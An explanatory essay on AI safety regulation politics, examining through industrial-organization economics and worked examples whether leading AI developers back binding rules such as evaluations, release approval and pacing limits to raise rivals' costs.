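# Why leading and lagging AI firms take opposite sides on binding safety rules

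## The firms, the rules and the claim

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he asked AI companies and governments to slow the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work could keep up. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, replied the next day in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down whenever they liked. If they did not, he wrote, the public would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, called the appeal "self-serving" because competitors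 were catching up and a slowdown would help whoever was in front.

Sacks and Burry were applying an argument from industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete. If obeying a regulation costs a firm's competitors more than it costs the firm, the firm may gain an advantage and so may ask for the regulation. Applied to AI, this is the rival-cost explanation, which holds that a developer supports a safety rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself. If the explanation is right, there should be a leader-laggard pattern, in which the developers with the best models favour binding rules while firms trying to catch up, young firms, and firms that let anyone download their models resist them. Sacks's phrase, "regulatory capture", is broader. It means that an industry steers its own regulation toward its private benefit, which it can do by weakening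 rules as well as by obtaining them.

Both sides agree that a binding rule would constrain rivals, and Amodei wants it to. He calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes in order to attack it. He also writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic will read that as an admission of commercial motive, while a sympathetic reader will see the ordinary way out of a race in which any firm that slows down alone falls behind. Because his words fit both readings, the dispute has to be judged on evidence about which firms support which rules, and when.

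### What a binding safety rule requires

A binding safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers, backed by penalties and meant to prevent severe harm such as a biological weapons attack, a large cyberattack, or people losing control of an AI system. A voluntary commitment may involve the same conduct without the penalty. Anthropic, for instance, voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Binding rules take five main forms, which differ considerably in cost.

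The mildest rule is a duty to publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Transparency laws like this came early, and Amodei (2026) gives a political reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. While AI's larger effects were still out of sight, he writes, such measures "felt like all that was possible"; he now thinks them insufficient. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a regulator when something has gone seriously wrong. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice include such a duty, but how much it covers depends on how it is interpreted. The drafters of the Act's definition of an incident had AI systems in mind, and the Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a purely literal reading could defeat the duty's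 purpose.

Anthropic's proposed framework, as The Decoder describes it, would require qualified third parties to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. In September, Amodei went further and proposed giving evaluators permanent, employee-like access, modeled on the supervisors bank regulators place among a bank's staff.

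Release approval gives a government agency the power to keep a model off the market or withdraw it. Amodei compares this to aircraft certification, and Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". By the end of November he wanted broader powers. According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), these would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

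The remaining form is a pacing limit, which deliberately restricts the speed of frontier AI development across firms, by agreement or by law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed pacing among five principles for legislation, alongside a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Under the speed limit, the more concrete of the two, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and regulators could extend the wait. Those figures come from *Anthropic* (2026), on the Greek business site ot.gr, which also reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

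A uniform rule puts the same duty on every developer it covers, whatever the developer's size or rank. Coverage depends on a threshold, a level of training computation or revenue above which the law applies, so a uniform rule can still leave out most of the industry. In the United States, a federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. "Floor" preemption leaves stricter state laws in force and "ceiling" preemption does not, so a company that asks Congress for a national standard may be asking for more regulation or for less.

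Compliance cost is what a firm spends or forgoes to obey a rule. Some of it is fixed, since a safety framework takes much the same effort to write whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Some of it rises with output, such as the cost of monitoring customers' use. The rest is delay, which may be the largest of the three in this industry. Anthropic has put off the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Amodei as calling that "very substantial", in a race where American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

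### Who leads, and by what measure

A leader is a developer whose best model is at or near the top of published capability measures. A fast follower has plenty of money and competes for the same customers, but its models trail the leaders' by months. An entrant is young or small, or builds on other firms' models, and has little revenue to spread fixed costs over. A diversified incumbent develops frontier models but earns most of its money from something else, such as search, software or cloud services. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run or modify after downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the developer cannot withdraw it. These categories overlap. Google, for example, is a diversified incumbent and, on most measures, a leader.

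The hedge "on most measures" is necessary because the ranking changes with the test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. According to Epoch AI, the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. By November, newer versions of the same product lines, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, headed the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

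The other widely cited yardstick is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When it moved to version 5 on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. A month later Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon to rank first with 65, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 wins only at the maximum effort setting, and that the top models all tie at 62 one step lower. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task.

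Other measures rank the firms differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a test of commercially valuable work, but judged it poor at software engineering. The website Arena asks users to choose between anonymous answers, so it measures preference more than ability. In its ranking for the last week of November, given in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google took the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth with the same score as third. Anthropic's best model was fifth, and OpenAI had none in the top ten.

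Meta is hard to classify as a leader or a laggard. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, while every model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 50 or less. The two models may have been closer on the versions in use when Astra came out, but scores on different versions come from different tests, so they cannot settle this. On a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 62 and Muse Spark 1.3 54 in September. Meta therefore trails on the tests but ranks near the top in users' votes, and anyone who counts its conduct for or against the leader-laggard pattern has to say which measure they are using.

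The firms also differ in where their revenue comes from. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, nearly all of which must come from AI models. Google and Meta can pay for their models out of advertising, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell models at a profit to justify their valuations, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's summary of research by the analyst firm RedMonk (*企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*). A comparable figure for Google, Meta or Microsoft would have to separate models from everything else they sell, so for firms other than Anthropic the table gives the source of income instead.

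Open weights are not the same as open source. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. It also reports that the French developer Mistral attaches a revenue-based restriction to the licence of its Medium 3.5 model.

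| Firm | Capability rank, late 2026 | Revenue | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top of the Epoch index with Anthropic, in Hong's account | Sale of access to its models; venture funding | Flagship models closed; gpt-oss models open-weight |
| Anthropic | First on the Artificial Analysis index at 65, as PYMNTS reported | Over $65 billion annualised in August, on the estimate of Cloutier and colleagues; listed on Nasdaq in November | Closed |
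| Google | First three places on Arena; second to Anthropic on Artificial Analysis | Mostly advertising, with cloud services | Gemini closed; Gemma open-weight |
| Microsoft | No model in Arena's top ten; long-standing partner of OpenAI | Mostly software and cloud services | Some small models open-weight |
| Meta | Level with third on Arena; 50 or below on Artificial Analysis in October | Mostly advertising | Llama open-weight; Muse Spark closed |
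| xAI | Grok 4.7 in 29th place on Arena's list for front-end coding | Part of Elon Musk's group of companies | Some older Grok models open-weight |
| Mistral | Below the leading Chinese open models, in Tech.eu's summary | Venture funding and sales to business | Open-weight, with licence limits |
| Cohere | No model in Arena's top ten | Venture funding and sales to business | Some models open-weight, with licence limits |
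| Andreessen Horowitz | Builds no models | Returns on its stakes in start-ups | Not applicable |

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on its index. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months rather than four, probably because the lag in months depends on the release date of the closed model that the open one has just matched, and closed releases arrive in jumps. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla got 4.4 months from different data, the length of task that models can complete, and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

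The gap is wider on some measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, one of the main worries behind safety rules. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap grew from 3 points to 12 when version 5 introduced new tests, or to 26 counting only models whose weights were already available for download. Not everyone who downloads the weights can run them. On Mozilla's own chart, the best open model that fits on a single server is ten points below the top.

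A legal wait of 60 to 90 days is long compared with leads of this size. If the rule applied to only one laboratory, it could use up most of that laboratory's lead, so even a company that doesn't want to harm its rivals would want the rule to cover them too.

### Four predictions

Taken at its word, the rival-cost explanation yields four predictions that the public record can contradict.

1. Leaders support uniform binding rules.
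2. Fast followers oppose them. They can pay for compliance, but a rule that slows everyone makes it harder to catch up.
3. Entrants and open-weight developers oppose them most, the entrants because fixed costs fall on little revenue, the open-weight developers because they cannot recall or monitor a model that others have downloaded.
4. A firm's stance changes when its rank does. Chance is least likely to produce this one, since it follows a single company through time while much else about the company stays the same.

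Reactions to Amodei's essay only partly fit the claim that leading firms support binding rules and lagging firms oppose them. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the need for a slower pace. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Those responses fit the claim, but Elon Musk also agreed, and his xAI is well down the rankings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and warned against control by "a handful of entities". Andreessen Horowitz does not appear in the rankings, yet its co-founder Marc Andreessen has likened AI regulation to Prohibition, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. A firm's position on a bill with penalties is better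 evidence than its agreement with an essay, which commits it to little.

Even if firms' positions on binding rules perfectly matched their places in the race, their motives would remain uncertain. Leading firms see the most capable models first, so they might worry and ask for rules before others do, with no thought of their competitors. Sacks partly conceded this when he told the two companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Firms could also have selfish motives unrelated to their rivals' costs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said the labs emphasized security because they had security products to sell, and Burry thought talk of danger was useful publicity before a stock market listing.

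Members of Congress will have to weigh such testimony soon. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Amodei published his principles for legislation four weeks after the elections, when the prospects for a bill were about to change, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) observed. Amodei (2023) had already testified to a Senate subcommittee about the risks and oversight of AI, as head of a company that the oversight would cover. A committee cannot easily do without such witnesses, because few people outside the laboratories have worked with the newest models.

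If firms support or oppose rules according to their competitive position, a leader's endorsement is weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is, and a follower's objection is weak evidence of how much the rule would harm the public. Testimony that runs against the witness's competitive interest deserves more weight. A rule that hurts a leader's rivals might still prevent a disaster. A company that wants regulation could be asked whether it would support the same duties if a threshold exempted its smaller competitors.

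## How a uniform rule can raise a leader's profit

The theory behind Sacks's accusation goes back to 1971, when the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries often want regulation. He wrote that regulation is typically "acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit. The state can compel people and firms cannot, so an industry with enough political influence will try to use that power. Stigler expected it to ask for cash subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash subsidies attract new firms that claim a share. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, worked through a case in which new firms qualify for the same subsidy as the established one. Competition passes the whole subsidy on to customers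 and the established firm earns nothing, so it has a reason to ask for a barrier to entry instead.

One of Stigler's examples is the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across states, Stigler found tighter limits where railway hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. He also found looser limits where roads were better, which would be expected even if legislatures cared only about their roads.

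Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though the article has become the standard reference for the idea. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses, with the line about industry acquiring regulation as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the idea from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms over small ones. This version suits AI better, since few people on either side deny that a powerful model could do harm.

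### The condition for a profitable cost increase

Stigler wrote mainly about what a whole industry wants from the state, but AI developers disagree with one another. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) offers a theory of competition between firms in the same market. A firm that wants to weaken its competitors can sell below cost, but then it loses money too, often faster than they do, and must hope they leave first. Raising their costs is cheaper. Competitors with higher costs sell less straight away, so the firm can raise its price or market share without waiting for anyone to leave. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can raise competitors' costs in this way while costing the stronger firm almost nothing.

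Their formal model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, the working-paper version of an article they published in 1987, show that tightening a rule pays the dominant firm if

(∂S/∂α) / (∂D/∂p − ∂S/∂p) > (∂C/∂α) / x

Here α is the strictness of the rule, p the market price, D customer demand and S the small firms' supply, while x and C are the dominant firm's output and total cost. The left side is the rise in price when the rule tightens slightly and the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged. The right side is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. Profit is output times the gap between price and average cost, so the firm gains if price rises by more than average cost. The condition is easiest to meet when the rule makes the small firms cut their supply sharply, costs the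 dominant firm little, and leaves customers with few alternatives.

### Two firms and six rules

A small example illustrates the condition. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the leader 20 and the follower 30. Under Cournot competition, each firm chooses its output, and the market settles where neither could raise its profit by changing its own output alone. The price is then 50. The leader sells 30 units for a profit of 900, and the follower sells 20 for a profit of 400.

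| Rule | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 900 | 400 |
| Adds 6 per unit to both firms' costs | 54 | 784 | 324 |
| Adds 3 per unit to the leader's, 9 to the follower's | 54 | 961 | 225 |
| Adds 3 per unit to the leader's only | 51 | 784 | 441 |
| Fixed cost of 300 each, both firms stay | 50 | 600 | 100 |
| Fixed cost of 500 each, the follower leaves | 60 | 1,100 | 0 |

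A rule that adds 6 to each firm's unit cost lowers both firms' profits. The price rises by only 4, because customers buy less, so each firm earns 2 less per unit and sells fewer units. The leader loses more money than the follower, 116 against 76, though a smaller share of its profit, 13 percent against 19. A leader that expected the rule to raise both firms' costs equally would have good reason to lobby against it.

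If the rule adds 3 to the leader's cost and 9 to the follower's, the price again rises by 4. That is more than the leader's extra 3, so its profit grows to 961, while the follower's falls to 225. The price in this market always rises by a third of the combined cost increase, so the leader gains only if the follower's cost rises by more than twice as much as the leader's. Salop and Scheffman's condition gives the same threshold. If the leader holds its output at 30, the follower cuts back and the price rises by half of the follower's extra cost, which exceeds the leader's extra cost only when the follower's is more than double.

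The multiple of two applies to a market of two firms. With three identical followers that all keep selling, each follower's unit cost has to rise by only a third more than the leader's, because the leader benefits as each of them cuts back. A rule that raises every firm's unit cost equally still hurts the leader. The leader's support therefore depends on the rule raising followers' unit costs by more than its own, though the difference can be smaller when there are more followers.

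A uniform rule can easily burden firms unequally, because the cost of complying depends on what a firm already does. A developer that tests its models before release and has staff for the purpose pays little more when a law requires testing, while a competitor that has skipped the tests pays for all of them. If Anthropic's 14-day trial of its proposed waiting period has taught it how to use such a wait, a law requiring one would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company starting afresh. A company that introduced safety measures because it believed in them would also have low compliance costs, so those costs are not evidence of a commercial strategy.

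Which firms a rule covers matters as much as the size of the burden. If the rule adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and nothing to the follower's, the leader's profit falls to 784 and the follower's rises to 441. The follower should then favor the law and the leader should oppose it, the reverse of their positions under the 3-and-9 rule. A law with a high coverage threshold comes close to this case. The prediction that leaders support binding rules and followers oppose them therefore holds only for rules that cover the followers. If a leader campaigns for a law that exempts most of its competitors, the rival-cost explanation doesn't fit its behavior, unless the law covers the competitors it worries about.

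The example leaves out time, so it cannot show how much a leader would lose from a mandatory wait. That loss depends on how close its rivals are.

### Fixed costs and exit

Large companies can bear the cost of a rule more easily than small ones because they spread it over more sales, but that alone doesn't raise their profit. People often give this advantage as the reason large companies like regulation. Peltzman's examples of it, as Conversable Economist gives them, are the American drug approval rules and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, both of which imposed high costs. A fixed cost, such as the price of an annual audit, doesn't depend on how much a firm sells, so it gives neither firm a reason to change its output. If each firm in the example has to pay 300, the price stays at 50, and the leader's profit falls by a third, from 900 to 600, while the follower's falls by three quarters,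 from 400 to 100.

The leader gains from a fixed cost only when the cost removes a competitor or keeps one out. If the cost exceeds 400, the follower cannot cover it and leaves the market. The leader then has a monopoly, sells 40 units at a price of 60, up from 50, and earns 1,600 before paying the fixed cost. Its profit is higher than the original 900 as long as the fixed cost is below 700. At a fixed cost of 500, for example, it earns 1,100.

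*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that, in a wide range of markets, a firm can profit from a rule that raises fixed costs, even when the rule costs that firm as much as its rivals or more. The main proof starts with identical firms, and the demand in the example can illustrate it. If every firm had a unit cost of 20, each would earn 256 before fixed costs in a market of four, 400 in a market of three and 711 in a market of two. When three firms are in the market, the fixed cost must already be at least 256, or a fourth would have entered, so each firm keeps at most 144. If one of them raises the fixed cost to 400, another leaves, and the remaining two keep 311 each. Raising the fixed cost is profitable because a firm gains more from the loss of each successive rival. The paper shows that profits behave this way in all the standard models in which firms choose quantities,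 and in a model of price competition between differentiated products.

In the two-firm example, a fixed cost above about 506 also makes it possible that the leader leaves and the follower becomes the monopolist. Hviid and Olczak rule out such outcomes by considering why a firm would raise everyone's costs. A firm that planned to leave would have done better to do nothing, so its rivals should infer that it means to stay and take over the market. The same inference means that a smaller cost can drive the follower out. If the follower expects the leader to sell a monopolist's 40 units, it can earn no more than 225 before fixed costs, so a cost of 300 makes it leave, and the leader then earns 1,300. The rule costing 300 hurts both firms only if the follower expects the leader to carry on as before. This argument relies on strong assumptions about how the firms reason, and a follower with patient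 investors might well stay to see whether the leader follows through.

By the same argument, a less efficient firm can exclude a more efficient one if their costs are not too far apart. In Hviid and Olczak's model, the firm that is able to raise the costs wins, whether or not it has the best product. They advise regulators to remember that a company that appears to argue against its own interests may be hoping for fewer competitors.

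For a rule to push a firm out of the market, it must also impose costs that the firm can avoid by leaving, such as the price of next year's audit. Money already spent on writing a safety framework doesn't count, because leaving won't bring it back. The size of the cost matters too. A company that can pay to train a frontier model is unlikely to leave over the price of an audit, so among AI developers the argument applies better to entrants than to fast followers.

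### Outbidding the opposition

A firm that would profit from a rule still has to get it passed, and its competitors can lobby against it. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, treat lobbying, litigation and campaign contributions as bids in an auction, where each firm will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose. If the higher bid wins, the rule passes only when the total gains exceed the total losses, meaning that it raises the industry's total profit.

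The 3-and-9 rule fails this test. The leader gains 61, but the follower would pay up to 175 to stop the rule, and the industry's total profit falls from 1,300 to 1,186. Even a rule that cost the leader nothing would have to add more than 12 to the follower's unit cost before the leader could outbid the follower. The fixed cost of 500 also fails, since the leader gains 200 and the follower loses 400. A fixed cost of 250 would pass if it made the follower leave, because the leader would gain 450 and the follower would lose 400. Under this theory, then, leaders have a motive to seek many rules that they should be unable to obtain.

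Salop and colleagues assume that consumers take no part and that each group of firms acts as one. In practice, each of several followers may leave the lobbying to the others, so that together they bid less than they stand to lose. Firms that have not yet entered the market bid least of all, because they have no investments to protect and lose little if they are excluded. Yet their output would hurt the leader as much as any other rival's. Salop and colleagues conclude that the leader gets more for its lobbying money by keeping out entrants than by burdening established rivals. If that holds for AI, rules that weigh on small or future developers deserve the most scrutiny, because those developers may not take part in the hearings.

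They also proposed using the theory as a test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to bring in extra profit, the self-interested explanation is ruled out. If it could, the question stays open, because a rule can benefit both the public and a group of producers. They admitted in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence of firms obtaining safety or environmental rules solely to profit from raising rivals' costs.

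### Allies with other motives

A leader that cannot outbid its competitors may win with the help of people who want the same rule for other reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle named this alliance after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegally while legal sellers are closed. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and expected the industries concerned to welcome his efforts to cut their costs, but some of their representatives feared that he would succeed.

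He also explained why officials like uniform rules. A simple rule for everyone leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and looks fair. A legislature may choose one for those reasons even if no leading firm lobbies for it.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written sixteen years later, Yandle added that profit-seekers care more about a rule's details than its principle. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales but would have opposed a ban on Sunday drinking. The moral campaigners also help monitor compliance, which saves the profit-seekers the trouble. Yandle regarded a stricter standard for new factories than for existing ones as a clue to the profit-seekers' influence. The equivalent in an AI law might be an approval requirement for new models that exempts those already on sale.

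Yandle's account implies that the alliance doesn't require the campaigners to deceive anyone, and that the bootlegger's profit doesn't make the Baptist wrong about drink. It fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because a single company may play both roles. Anthropic's managers could fear catastrophe and also see that a rule would slow their competitors. The details such a company chooses are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation, provided the safest version of a clause isn't also the most profitable.

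### When the burdened rivals gain too

In the two-firm example, one firm gains from higher costs only when the other loses, because the example assumes constant unit costs. Salop and colleagues show that both groups can profit if a rule raises the cost of the last units produced by more than it raises the average cost of all units. The last units set the price, so the price rises by more than the average cost does. Salop and Scheffman construct a case in which the small firms sell nothing until their costs go up. The higher costs make it harder for them to expand, so the dominant firm no longer has to keep its price low enough to keep them out. It raises its price, and the small firms begin to sell. Salop and Scheffman write that calling such conduct predatory would be a mistake and that "collusive" may be more accurate.

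A uniform restriction can raise profits even in an industry without leaders and followers. *Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) describes 76 identical firms that sell at a price of 62 and make no profit. They are not allowed to fix prices, but they agree to restrictions that make each additional unit more expensive to produce. The price rises to 75 and each firm earns about 11. New firms then enter until there are 104 and none makes a profit, although the price stays at 75. Raising fixed costs, or raising the cost of every unit by the same amount, would not have helped the original firms. No restriction would have helped them if the demand curve had been flat enough.

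When leaders and followers both support a rule, the rival-cost explanation fails, but the firms may still be acting for profit. A pacing limit might raise every developer's profit if it held down spending that each undertakes only because the others do. In that case, Altman's agreement with Amodei would be weak evidence of which of them expected to gain on the other.

### Whether such strategies pay

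Boudreaux, in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990), doubted that a company could gain an advantage over its rivals through exclusive contracts, such as a juice company buying up the rights to all the best oranges. He argued that this would work only if the company's competitors and suppliers didn't know its plan. Orange growers gain by alerting their other customers, who then bid for the oranges too, and no company ends up with an advantage. Defenders of the strategy reply that the company can still outbid its rivals because consumers, who lose most from a monopoly, are too scattered to help fund the rivals' bids. Boudreaux thought this reply assumed that the monopoly already existed.

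Unlike a contract, a bill has to be public, so the firms it would burden have time to organise against it, as some AI companies have done. Once it passes, however, those firms cannot avoid it by switching suppliers, and the leading firm doesn't have to keep paying to maintain it. Its rivals can still ask the legislature for an exemption.

Stigler observed that politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent. A leader that asks for a rule covering everyone may therefore end up with one that covers mainly itself. In the example, that rule costs the leader 116 and earns the follower 41.

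## Models of AI development under safety rules

Several recent models of AI development include time, which the earlier example of a rule raising two firms' costs left out. Some add the possibility that a disaster at one company would ruin its competitors too, and others assume that one company depends on the safety work of another whose AI model it builds on. Few of these models predict that leaders will support a rule while followers oppose it.

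### A two-month review and a four-month lead

Suppose the leader has just finished a new model and the follower will finish an equally good one in four months. A law then requires a two-month review before release. If the law covers both companies, the leader releases in month two and the follower in month six, so the lead is still four months. If it covers only the leader, the follower releases in month four, and the lead falls to two months.

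Suppose a company earns 10 a month while it alone sells the new generation of model, 4 while the two companies are level, and 1 while it is behind. The table shows each company's earnings over a year. In the last two rows, the follower copies the leader, so it cannot start its four months of work until it can study the leader's released model.

| Case | Lead in months | Leader's earnings | Follower's earnings |
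|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4 | 72 | 36 |
| Review of both | 4 | 72 | 36 |
| Review of the leader only | 2 | 60 | 42 |
| Review of both, follower copies | 6 | 84 | 30 |
| Review of the leader only, follower copies | 4 | 72 | 36 |

When the follower works independently, a review of both companies costs neither of them anything, because it moves the whole sequence back by two months. This probably understates the cost, since a new generation would earn more than the old one even after the follower had caught up. If each company then earned 5 a month from the new models, the review would cost each of them 2. In either case, the follower has no more reason than the leader to object. A follower that copies the leader has more reason, because the leader's delayed release holds up its work and the review of its own model delays it again. The prediction that followers oppose a uniform delay therefore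 depends on how much they learn from the leaders' products.

A leader that cares only about money refuses to submit to the review alone, which would cost it 12, but accepts a law that covers everyone, which costs it little and may even earn it 12. A leader that also fears an accident might value a review of its own model at 5 and a review of the follower's model at another 5. It still won't go first, since 5 doesn't make up for 12, but it supports the law, which gives it 10 worth of safety. Both leaders take the same position. The cautious leader can sincerely ask for a rule that it won't follow on its own, because going first would halve its lead and leave the follower's model unreviewed.

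The two leaders differ only when safety and profit conflict. The cautious one would accept a review of both companies even if it cost up to 10, and it would go first if it valued its own review at more than 12. A costly self-imposed delay is thus better evidence of caution than support for a law, unless the publicity is worth as much as the delay costs. It would also be informative if a leader agreed to a rule that exempted its smaller competitors, but either kind of leader might refuse if an exempt competitor was only a few months behind.

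Whether a rule covers every company matters even more when the rule delays development instead of release. A two-month review before release makes each product two months late, so a leader four months ahead that faced it alone would stay two months ahead. A two-month wait before a company may use its newest model to build the next one, like the speed limit Amodei has proposed, delays the leader again with every generation. If the follower were exempt, the four-month lead would be gone after two generations. Many leads are shorter than that. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on Epoch's index in September was so short that a two-month review of OpenAI alone would have put it behind.

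### When a disaster would ruin both companies

An older family of models treats AI development as a race in which companies can save time by skipping safety work. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study a version in which the government licenses private regulators to inspect developers. A regulator first decides whether to pay for good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to take precautions. A company that skips them develops faster but risks a disaster, and it has to slow to a fraction of the safe speed if the regulator catches it.

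Without inspection, a careful company loses the race to a careless one and still pays for its precautions. But two careless companies may do worse than two careful ones. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, and precautions cost little, both companies are better off if both are careful once the chance of disaster exceeds a third. Both would then want enforcement, and neither would be careful without it. If the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, Bova and colleagues call the same enforcement over-regulation. The companies in this model are identical, so it doesn't show how the interests of leading and lagging firms differ.

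Twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models the pacing he had asked for. They study when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, below one. A disaster can strike while the better firm's capability is above the threshold, and the danger generally grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

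The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Racing is faster than keeping pace with safety by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this value, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms together, and permanent joint pacing cannot last. If one firm speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, its profits grow faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the other firm is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects the other to.

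In this model, a leader that asks for a rule on everyone but won't slow down alone thinks the danger to its business is in the middle range, large enough to justify a joint slowdown but too small to justify slowing down alone. The leader needn't care about the public for this to hold, since the model counts only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

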